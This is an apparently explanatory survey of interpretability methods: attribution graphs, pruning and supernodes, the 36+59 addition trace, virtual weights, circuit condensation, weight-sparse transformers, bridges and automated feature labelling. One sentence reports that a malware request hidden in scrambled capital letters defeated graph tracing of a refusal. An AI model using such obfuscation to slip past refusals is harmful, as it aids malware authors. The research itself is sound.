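Two scores measure what a graph still explains. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors, which is 0.82 in the example. The completeness score gives partial credit: it asks how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than an error. After pruning, the removed nodes count as errors. On one prompt about an invented acronym, Ameisen and colleagues got these results:

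| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

There is no obvious place to stop, and Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary.

This prompt is also an easy one, and many pruned graphs are far larger. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, reports a median of 310 nodes after pruning for features in the model's image stream and 493 for features in its text stream. The text graphs were smaller before pruning but shrank less, because influence in them was spread more evenly over many features.

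Ignoring signs also has a drawback, because the ranking treats inputs of +5 and −5 as large influences even though they cancel out. Still, the ranking isn't arbitrary. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that removing the first feature had on the second.

Another way to get a small graph is to train a sparser transcoder and prune less. Lindsey and colleagues found that it works best to combine the two, training the transcoder to have five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain and then pruning the rest.

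### Grouping features by hand

Ameisen and colleagues group features into supernodes to reduce hundreds of nodes to a diagram. In the acronym prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers treat them as one because only the word's first letter matters here and all three connect to the same later features.

Depending on the graph, the researchers group features that fire in similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges. They tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or by their connections, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed.

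The person drawing the diagram groups features by hand, so they decide which similarity counts. In a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the Michael Jordan supernode includes a feature that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on the name. They also decide what to leave out. Ameisen and colleagues often omit features they consider necessary but dull, such as one that marks the prompt as a maths problem, and they deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour the final diagram explains. The completeness scores above therefore apply to the pruned graph, not the diagram that most readers see.

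Grouping features also makes it harder to compare prompts. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. A "say during" supernode would therefore have different members on different prompts, and someone would have to judge whether these groups represent the same thing.

A LessWrong post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, makes some progress on automating this step by grouping features by how they respond to prompts that vary one concept at a time. On two graphs about capital cities, the resulting subgraphs had an average replacement score of 0.53 and a completeness of 0.83. This is limited evidence that the grouping would work elsewhere, because there were only two graphs and both covered a popular test case.

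### A worked example: 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Addition is a good test because there are only 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could run every one and plot which problems activate each feature.

Tracing the connections revealed several parallel paths. In the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, "_6 + _9", which then activates features for sums ending in 5. In the magnitude path, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 activate a feature for sums around 92. Another path has moderate precision, between those two. Near the end, features for sums ending in 95 combine the last digit with the rough size, and the model answers 95. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers.

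The pair features work like entries in an addition table. The model needs an intermediate step of this kind because a feature adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A "sum is 5" feature built directly from the two numbers can't fire for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also firing for 1 + 3, 2 + 4 or both. For example, if it gets one unit of input when the first number is 1 or 2, gets one unit when the second is 3 or 4, and has a threshold of 1.5, it fires for all four pairs. No choice of weights avoids the problem, because the input totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 always add up to the same amount as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are above the threshold, at least one of the others must be as well. A feature for a single pair avoids this problem, and later features can collect all the pairs that give the same last digit.

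To test the diagram, the researchers suppressed one supernode at a time in the original model and measured the effect on the others. Suppressing either last-digit feature also suppressed the "_6 + _9" feature and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the magnitude path mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features suppressed the magnitude path and left the last-digit path mostly intact. This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate.

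The diagram predicts which path an intervention will damage, but not which wrong digit will come out. With "_6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. That looks like the correct tens digit followed by the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing "_9" should give the last digit of 6 + 6, and so 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to take such numerology too seriously.

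The interventions are also rather forceful. "Suppressing" a feature means setting it to the negative of its original value, which it never reaches on a real input. Setting features to zero often didn't change the output enough, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism, so the researchers had to go further. With attention frozen, intervening on a feature is almost bound to change the features it feeds directly, since the edge measures that same linear effect. The informative results are therefore the effects further along, such as the drop in the features for sums ending in 5.

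Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence from Kantamneni and others that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs of the same task show table entries. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structure because they are trained to preserve information but not shape. Ameisen and colleagues see less of a conflict, since their features resemble high- and low-precision versions of the trigonometric method. Either way, the table entries may partly result from using transcoders.

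### What frozen attention leaves out

In a companion paper of case studies, the Anthropic team reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The team, who know the method best, judged for themselves which insights were satisfying.

Frozen attention is one frequent cause of failure. The graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the attention heads attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The model found it using heads that attend to a token that followed an earlier copy of the current word. This key step happens entirely in the attention pattern, so it doesn't appear in the graph.

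The gap is more serious when the mechanism isn't already known. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B", the option for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers investigated separately and found three features that seem to fire on correct options and that matter causally, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

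In principle, the method extends to attention. An attention head's score for a pair of positions is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. If each vector is a sum of feature contributions, the score is a sum over pairs of features. For "Aunt Sally", an important pair would be "the current word is Aunt" on the query side and "the previous word was Aunt" on the key side. But the number of pairs makes this difficult. With 235 active features at each position, the average for Haiku's largest transcoder, each head could have about 55,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. Several heads may also perform one function together, so studying them separately could be misleading.

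*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through feature interactions and adds these explanations to attribution graphs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public version for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, in which trained stand-ins replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs. For each attention node, the tool lists the feature pairs that contributed most to where it attends. The problem is still open, though. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that researchers lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token, and proposes splitting the space that queries and keys share into a few readable components.

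Graphs can fail for other reasons. When a user hid a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused. Graphs also show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that stay off when it recognises a name, and if one is wrongly turned off, the model can make up an answer. The researchers looked for such features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair.

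### From one prompt to all prompts

An attribution graph records a single run of a model. Lindsey and colleagues call it an execution trace rather than an algorithm. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds *x* and *y*. To describe the model in general, researchers need connections that don't depend on the prompt.

Part of each edge already has this property. When a source feature's output travels straight through the residual stream to the target, without passing through attention, its effect is the source's activation times a constant. Ameisen and colleagues call that constant a virtual weight:

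*V*(*i*→*j*) = (sum of source *i*'s decoder vectors for the layers before target *j*) · (encoder vector of *j*)

Anyone with the transcoder can calculate all the virtual weights without running a prompt, but interference makes them hard to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair overlaps a little and has a non-zero weight, even if the two features are never active together. When the researchers listed the largest virtual weights of a feature for naming games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. In a larger sample, they checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. Some of those pairs might be active together in other text, but most of their weights are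 probably interference.

The researchers' correction is called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA(*i*→*j*) = *V*(*i*→*j*) × E[*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ] / E[*a*ⱼ]

Here *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are the activations of the source and the target, and E is the average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, counting each token in proportion to how active the target is. (A simpler version counts every token on which the target is active equally, but weak activations tend to be polysemantic.) Consider four possible sources for a target that always fires at the same strength:

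| Source | Virtual weight | Source's average activation when the target fires | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful connection | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Interference | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny weight, very active source | 0.01 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Source that switches the target off | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The correction is meant to remove large weights that have no effect, as in the second row. For the games feature, many more of the top connections made sense after the correction. The last two rows show its faults. A negligible weight can rank highest because its source happens to be very active when the target is, so TWERA partly measures which features occur together rather than which affect each other. A source that reliably prevents the target from firing is never active alongside it, so TWERA discards the connection even though the source has a real effect. TWERA also omits everything that travels through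 attention.

Studying a narrow subject can be safer. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems, and most of the virtual weights between them were then easy to interpret. For instance, features for answers ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. The single trace for 36 + 59 is one part of a more general addition table. But addition is unusual in having a complete list of inputs, which doesn't exist for the requests a model ought to refuse, for example.

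### Smaller graphs without retraining the model

In 2026, researchers tried to make graphs smaller or easier to compute. Arora and colleagues trace raw neurons without using a replacement model. Other methods change the model more, which makes it less certain that the result explains the original.

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, leave both the model and its cross-layer transcoder as they are. Their aim is to avoid paying a language model to describe features that don't matter, so they prune before they label. They compare a prompt with an altered version that has a different right answer. Each feature's score is

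(change in activation × vector the feature writes) · gradient of the answer

added up over all the places it writes to. Only the features with the largest scores stay. A second version looks again at features near the cutoff and tests them in pairs with features already chosen. If two features recover 1 unit of the behaviour each on their own but 5 units together, their synergy is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, and the borderline feature moves up the ranking.

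They tested this on indirect object identification, in which the model should continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". With synergy, 50 features per prompt did about as well as 75 chosen by other methods, leaving a third fewer features to label. But 50 features recovered only 30% of the preference for the right name in Llama-3.2-1B, and 200 recovered 43%. In Gemma-2-2B the figures were 34% and 55%, with large differences between prompts. A list of 50 labelled features is short, but it leaves out most of the behaviour. Any mismatch between the transcoder and the model also carries over, because the list is made of transcoder features.

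Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the weights. They approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

*W* ≈ *AB*

Each column of *A*, together with the matching row of *B*, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The fitting procedure minimises the error on typical activations while keeping the number of non-zero entries within a set limit. Fitting a single matrix in GPT-2 took a few thousand tokens of text, compared with roughly a million for transcoders. The resulting circuits also needed fewer connections to reproduce a behaviour. Factorisations that matched the matrix exactly but had few zeros needed more connections, so the benefit comes from the zeros rather than from factorising the matrix.

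Replacing one matrix leaves the rest of the model untouched, so Yan and colleagues can check how much the replacement changes its predictions. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 at once, the errors built up and the loss reached 3.90. Fine-tuning the non-zero values lowered it to 3.44, but this trained the network to predict text rather than to match GPT-2, so the result could be a good language model that works somewhat differently. They also score each circuit against the replacement it came from. They acknowledge that a similar loss doesn't guarantee agreement on every input, and that a different starting point or sparsity budget could produce different units. Their largest test, on Qwen3.5-27B, covers a single matrix.

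### Retraining the model to have a smaller circuit

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) changes the model itself so that a chosen behaviour needs fewer connections. The nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, not features, and GPT-2 has 2,041 possible edges between them. Cutting an edge means replacing the value it carries with the one from an altered prompt.

Each round has four steps:

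1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated effect on the behaviour.
2. Cut the weakest 30%.
3. Train a small add-on to the weights, called a low-rank adapter, so that the reduced network matches the original model's output probabilities. The original weights stay fixed.
4. Keep the cut only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts other text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo the round and try a cut half as large.

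Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion weights. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the final circuit was smaller than the best one an established search method found in the unmodified model. It was 8.1 times smaller on average and 316 times smaller in the most extreme run. The average reduction was about 18-fold for identifying indirect objects and for repeating an earlier sequence, but only 2.7-fold for completing Python documentation. The same search without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, so most of the gain comes from changing the weights.

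A computer can test every subset of edges in a circuit with 13 edges, which has 8,192 subsets, but not in one with 400 edges, which has 2⁴⁰⁰. Of the 19 circuits small enough to check this way, 11 contained no smaller circuit that still worked. The edge count makes the method look better than it is, because each head or MLP is itself complicated and the count leaves out whatever the adapter does.

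Strictly, the small circuit explains the adapted model, though there is some evidence that it also helps explain the original. The two gave the same answer on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and nearly all the surviving edges had already ranked highly in the original. But they work differently. Earlier researchers had identified 26 heads in GPT-2 that handle indirect objects, including backups that take over when the main heads fail. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, only 17 of them from that list, and it lacks three of the eight backups. According to the earlier account, swapping one internal signal should flip the model's answer. It did so in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in the unmodified model. The condensed circuit fits the earlier account better than GPT-2 does, probably because the training removed some of the alternative routes.

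An engineer who needs to know why a deployed model made a mistake should treat a condensed circuit as a hypothesis and test it on that model. Deploying the adapted model instead would remove the mismatch between the circuit and the deployed model for that one behaviour, but would raise perplexity by a median of 9% on text that the procedure had not used.

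## Training networks to have readable connections

Circuit condensation simplifies one behaviour of a finished model. A more radical approach is to train a model with few connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced nearly all of a language model's weights to be exactly zero, then looked for circuits among the rest. The quotation-mark circuit in OpenAI's announcement comes from this work.

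Each number in the residual stream is called a channel. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron reads every channel. If a neuron can read only a few, a concept spread over many channels is harder to use, so training favors keeping the concept in one place. A LessWrong post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, adds that limiting connections is a simple way to be sure that the parts interact sparsely, with no interference weights.

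### Keeping only the largest weights

The model is otherwise close to GPT-2. Most versions have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and they learned from Python code that earlier OpenAI models had written. Each training step has two parts:

1. Calculate the usual update and apply it to every weight, including those currently at zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries furthest from zero and set the others to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.

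Training also updates the zeroed weights, so a removed connection can return. Suppose the smallest nonzero weight in a matrix is 0.010. If the next update moves a zeroed weight to 0.012, that weight replaces the 0.010 weight, which is set to zero.

Gao and colleagues start training with all weights free to be non-zero, then usually lower the number allowed steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains non-zero. They also aim to leave each neuron at least four connections, so that fewer neurons stop responding altogether, and they let only about a quarter of the activations be non-zero at any one point in the model.

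One table stays dense and adjusts the prediction for the next token using only the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. The table is large but easy to interpret, since each entry shows how much one token raises or lowers the chance of another coming next.

### Finding the circuit for a task

To compare models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small Python tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model must close a string with the right quotation mark. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python has different syntax for adding to each.

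The researchers then search for the smallest circuit that can do each task. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel therefore counts as three nodes and two edges.

The search gives each node a number between −1 and 1. Nodes with positive numbers stay, and the others are fixed at their average activation over the training text. Training adjusts these numbers, while the model's weights stay the same, to lower

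task loss + *c* × number of nodes kept

where *c* sets the price of a node. A hard switch between "keep" and "remove" has no useful gradient, so the procedure borrows the gradient of a smooth curve. Afterwards it looks for the number of nodes that just reaches a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The result depends heavily on the search settings, so the researchers ran 256 searches for each combination of model and task.

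At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense one. For a model of fixed size, allowing fewer non-zero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider without adding non-zero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better.

The circuits were sufficient, since the model still did the tasks with everything else fixed at its average. The search selects circuits for sufficiency, though, so the test of necessity is more informative. When the researchers removed only a task's circuit, the model's performance on that task collapsed.

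Sparse training doesn't guarantee that the circuits extracted from a network are necessary for its tasks. Yan and colleagues trained their own weight-sparse version of GPT-2 for comparison and extracted circuits for four tasks. On two of them, removing the circuit barely hurt performance or even improved it. Their model was much less sparse, with about a third of its weights non-zero, and it had no limit on activations.

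The circuit search can also give misleading results. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer models on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the model should continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is", and the same sentence about Rita with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she". Drori set removed nodes to zero rather than to their averages, which gave smaller circuits in his models. Even so, the search can build a circuit for something the model never does, so small size on its own is poor evidence that a circuit explains the model's behavior. Drori attributes the problem to the search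 rather than to sparse training.

### Closing a string

The first circuit that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand is the one for closing strings, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Each string in the task opens with a parenthesis and a quotation mark, as in a Python print statement. The circuit works as follows:

1. **Two residual channels hold the opening token.** One is for double quotation marks and the other for single ones.
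2. **Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels.** The first detects a quotation mark of either kind. The second tells the kinds apart.
3. **The neurons write to two more channels.** The detector's channel is positive for both marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
4. **An attention head in layer 10 finds the mark.** Its key reads the detector's channel, so the opening mark scores highly and the words inside the string don't. Its query at the last token is close to a positive constant.
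5. **The same head copies the type.** Its value reads the type channel and carries the result to a fifth residual channel at the last token. A positive number there favours a double mark, and a negative one favours a single mark.

A simplified calculation shows why the circuit needs two neurons. Let *d* be 1 for a double mark and *s* be 1 for a single mark, and use weights of 1 and −1 with no activation function:

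detector = *d* + *s*

type = *d* − *s*

The detector is 1 for either mark, so attention can use it to locate the mark but not to distinguish the two kinds. The type is 1 for one kind and −1 for the other, so it encodes the answer, but a key based on it would give the two marks opposite scores.

Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all the training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. They also looked at how the nodes behave outside the task. Throughout the training data, the attention head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this node because it was unusually clean, and some of the others have more than one meaning.

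The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The researchers think that, with so few edges to examine, someone could work out the circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task beforehand.

### Counting brackets

A harder task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A list nested inside another list needs two. Gao and colleagues are reasonably confident that the model counts brackets in three steps.

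First, the code for an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. Second, an attention head in layer 2 adds these together, giving a value that is high at each opening bracket. This head's query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to every token. It therefore averages the bracket signal over the text so far, and writes the result to one residual channel as a measure of depth. Third, a head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. This head can also attend to a "sink", an extra option that contributes nothing. In a flat list, most of the attention goes to the sink, so the head writes almost nothing. In a nested list, the query is large enough to draw attention away from the sink, and the head writes a signal for two closing brackets.

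The average is the weak point, because it depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (correct) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (correct) |
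| Flat list after a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |

The researchers tested both predicted failures. They put an unmatched opening bracket in a code comment before a flat list, and the model closed the list with two brackets. When they made nested lists very long, the complete model, not just the extracted circuit, closed each with one bracket. The errors varied with the strength of the depth channel.

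Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Predicting behavior on unseen inputs is a much stronger test of an explanation than checking that the circuit can do the task the search was tuned for, and here the explanation led researchers to a fault in models they hadn't analyzed. This result doesn't show that dense models count brackets in the same way, since they could fail on long lists for other reasons.

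This diagram also needed more editing than the one for strings. In the complete model, layer 3 amplifies the depth signal. The researchers deleted that step and scaled up the output of layer 2 to compensate. To justify this, they replaced layer 3's contribution with a linear function of layer 2's, which raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the diagram add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

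The third circuit tracks the type of a variable called "current". One head copies the variable's name to where the program assigns it a value. When the name appears again, a second head finds the matching copy and retrieves the type. This explanation is only partial, even though the seven attention channels involved have just 100 edges.

### What it costs

Each of these circuits took about a day of one researcher's work, including deleting leftover nodes by hand and testing each node's description. The researchers chose the three tasks because their circuits looked simple, so circuits for the other 17 tasks would probably take longer. In the more complex circuits, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

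Computing power is a bigger obstacle, because a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. The zeros save little work because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't fit into blocks. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Training also has to calculate updates for all the weights to find out which ones to keep. Gao and colleagues think that better software would help but that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

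Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which Barez and colleagues still described as a challenge in November 2026. Gao and colleagues don't expect to train the most capable models this way. They hope to build readable models up to roughly the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and to learn which kinds of circuit to look for in larger ones.

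### From a sparse model to an ordinary one

That plan depends on sparse and dense models working in similar ways. The tokens that a sparse model predicts poorly are largely the ones that a dense model predicts poorly, and the agreement is about as close as between two dense models with different random starting points. This is some evidence that the models work similarly, although similar errors can come from different mechanisms.

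Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained versions of a model with 416 million weights to predict steps in short logical proofs, then compared circuits extracted from a dense version and from one with 75% of its weights at zero. The two sets of circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes barely more than expected by chance. The most important attention heads seemed to overlap far more, but much of that overlap disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally ranked heads at random. This kind of comparison can miss an algorithm that both models use but carry out in different places. Still, the results give little support for inferring a dense model's wiring from a sparse model's.

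Gao and colleagues tried to force a match with bridges, which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense model. There is one bridge before each attention and MLP block. Its encoder converts dense activations into sparse ones, and its decoder converts them back. The sparse model and the bridges train together on three goals in addition to predicting text:

- Each translation should be close to the other model's real activations.
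- If the dense model starts a calculation and the sparse model finishes it, the output should match the dense model's.
- The same should hold if the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to take each block from either the sparse or the dense model. The training covers only the combinations that switch between models once, so it never includes a sparse block with dense blocks on both sides.

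To test the bridges, the researchers picked a channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark. They measured how its activation differs between single- and double-quoted strings, translated the difference through a bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations on a double-quoted string. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. Altering a channel that records whether a line of code should end in a colon also moved the dense model's prediction in the intended direction, but less steeply.

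Two tests on one four-layer model are very little evidence, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The tests show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that carries the relevant information, but not that the dense model computes or uses that information through the steps in the sparse circuit. Someone with labelled examples could probably find a similar direction without training a sparse model.

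Bridges also still require a lot of compute, because each dense model needs its own sparse partner. Gao and colleagues suggest training the partner only on a narrow set of important cases, such as refusals or deception. Other researchers make an existing model sparser instead. Yan and colleagues factorised all of GPT-2's attention and MLP matrices and fine-tuned the result. It predicted text about as well as their weight-sparse model with the same number of non-zero weights, and needed 21 million tokens of text instead of 2.9 billion.

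Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, make attention sparse but leave the weights dense. They add a gate between every pair of positions in the text, then train the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping the loss below a set limit. They tested this on OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion weights and is much larger than any model Gao and colleagues trained. Only 0.44% of the links between positions stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits needed between 5 and 97 times fewer of these links, depending on the model and task. The method addresses the attention patterns that attribution graphs leave out, but the MLPs are as hard to read as before.

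Training can also restrict activations alone. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. For most of the prompts they tried, a few dozen neurons or fewer were enough to reproduce the model's prediction, and the median was 12. Each of these circuits covers a single prompt, whereas those of Gao and colleagues cover a whole task. Each neuron in the five-layer model also still has a full set of connections.

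### Explaining one weight at a time

All the circuits so far were found by starting from a task that someone thought to test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, start from a single weight and ask when it matters across all kinds of text. They set the weight to zero, find the places where the model's predictions change most, and show these to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python rules that might describe when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

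Two checks decide whether a rule is any good. Let *L* be the model's normal loss and *L*(none) its loss with the weight removed everywhere. *L*(rule) is the loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies, and *L*(rest) is the loss with the weight kept only where it doesn't. Then:

recovery = 1 − (*L*(rule) − *L*) / (*L*(none) − *L*)

inverse = 1 − (*L*(rest) − *L*) / (*L*(none) − *L*)

A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. Keeping the weight only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0001, so the recovery is 0.9. Keeping it only where the rule doesn't apply reduces the increase to 0.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. The rule's score is the lower of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Here the score is 0.8, which is above the pass mark of 0.75.

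A rule may apply to at most half of all tokens, because a rule that applied to every token would get a perfect score without explaining anything. A random rule that applies to 40% of tokens would score about 0.4, well below the pass mark.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested samples of non-zero MLP weights from four models. They scored each rule on the text it came from, on new text, and on ten further samples of new text. They counted a weight as robust only if its average score over the ten samples was reliably high.

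| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The sparse one has about six times as many robustly explained weights as the other. The exact percentages are less dependable, since using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

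Part of the gap comes from how much individual weights affect the loss. In the sparse models, some weights have a large effect, and about a quarter of those have a robust explanation. Dense models have hardly any weights with a large effect, because they spread each computation over many connections. The method can't find a rule for a weight whose effect is too small to distinguish from noise, even if a group of such weights has a clear function.

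Looking at weights can reveal structure that a neuron's activation doesn't show. One neuron in the sparse code model responds to numbers, and different weights among its nine inputs matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Another weight, part of the string-closing circuit, stops the model from closing a string too early. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, because the token alone doesn't show whether a string is open. A rule that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83.

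Many of the unexplained weights may also need richer rules. The Python rules can't easily express meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, or keep track of something over a long passage. Even a perfect rule would describe only when a weight matters. Someone who knows that a weight matters at "import" would still have to trace its connections to find out what it computes there.

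## Describing parts in words with the help of language models

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a language model write their Python rules, and researchers also leave most feature labelling to language models because there are so many features. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million, which would take a person 57 years to label at one a minute without a break. Since at least 2024, researchers have also trained language models to describe a whole activation vector without first splitting it into features. In November 2026, a group at MIT asked a language model to read a network's raw weights. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so most of the difficulty is in checking what they write.

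### Proposing and scoring a label

The usual procedure for labelling a feature has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and record where the feature activates, and how strongly.
2. Show a language model some of these passages, with the activations marked, and ask it for a short label.
3. Give the label and some new passages to a judge, usually another language model, and ask it to predict the activations.
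4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The passages in step 3 have to be new, because otherwise a label that merely listed the examples would score well. A common score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the judge predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.97 even though the judge missed one of the two tokens on which the feature was active, because strong activations dominate this kind of score.

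Predicting a number for every token is slow. It is faster to have the judge predict only whether each passage activates the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source system that writes and scores labels for sparse autoencoder features, and introduces five scoring techniques.

The result of a yes-or-no test depends heavily on which passages are used as examples that don't activate the feature. Suppose a feature activates only on clauses about ending a contract, and its label is "legal language". The judge will get nearly all the other passages right if they are recipes and sports reports, but it will do little better than guessing if they are other parts of contracts.

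The labeller also has to be designed to pick out informative details. When Lin and colleagues labelled the neurons of OpenAI's weight-sparse code model, a general-purpose labeller produced "snippets of code", which describes all of that model's input, while a labeller designed for Python produced "for loop and its iterable". They also labelled each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. One neuron was most strongly positive on the keyword "for" and most strongly negative on the function "sorted", so a single label would have had to cover both.

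### A label that fits only the strongest examples

Many labels come from the passages that activate a feature most strongly, which can be a small and unusual sample. Take an invented feature whose strongest examples are nearly all football results:

| Activation | Share of all activations | Typical text | Share that "football results" fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 2% | Arsenal won 3–1 | 95% |
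| 4 to 8 | 18% | She won the final 6–4, 6–2 | 30% |
| Below 4 | 80% | The committee voted 7–2 | 5% |

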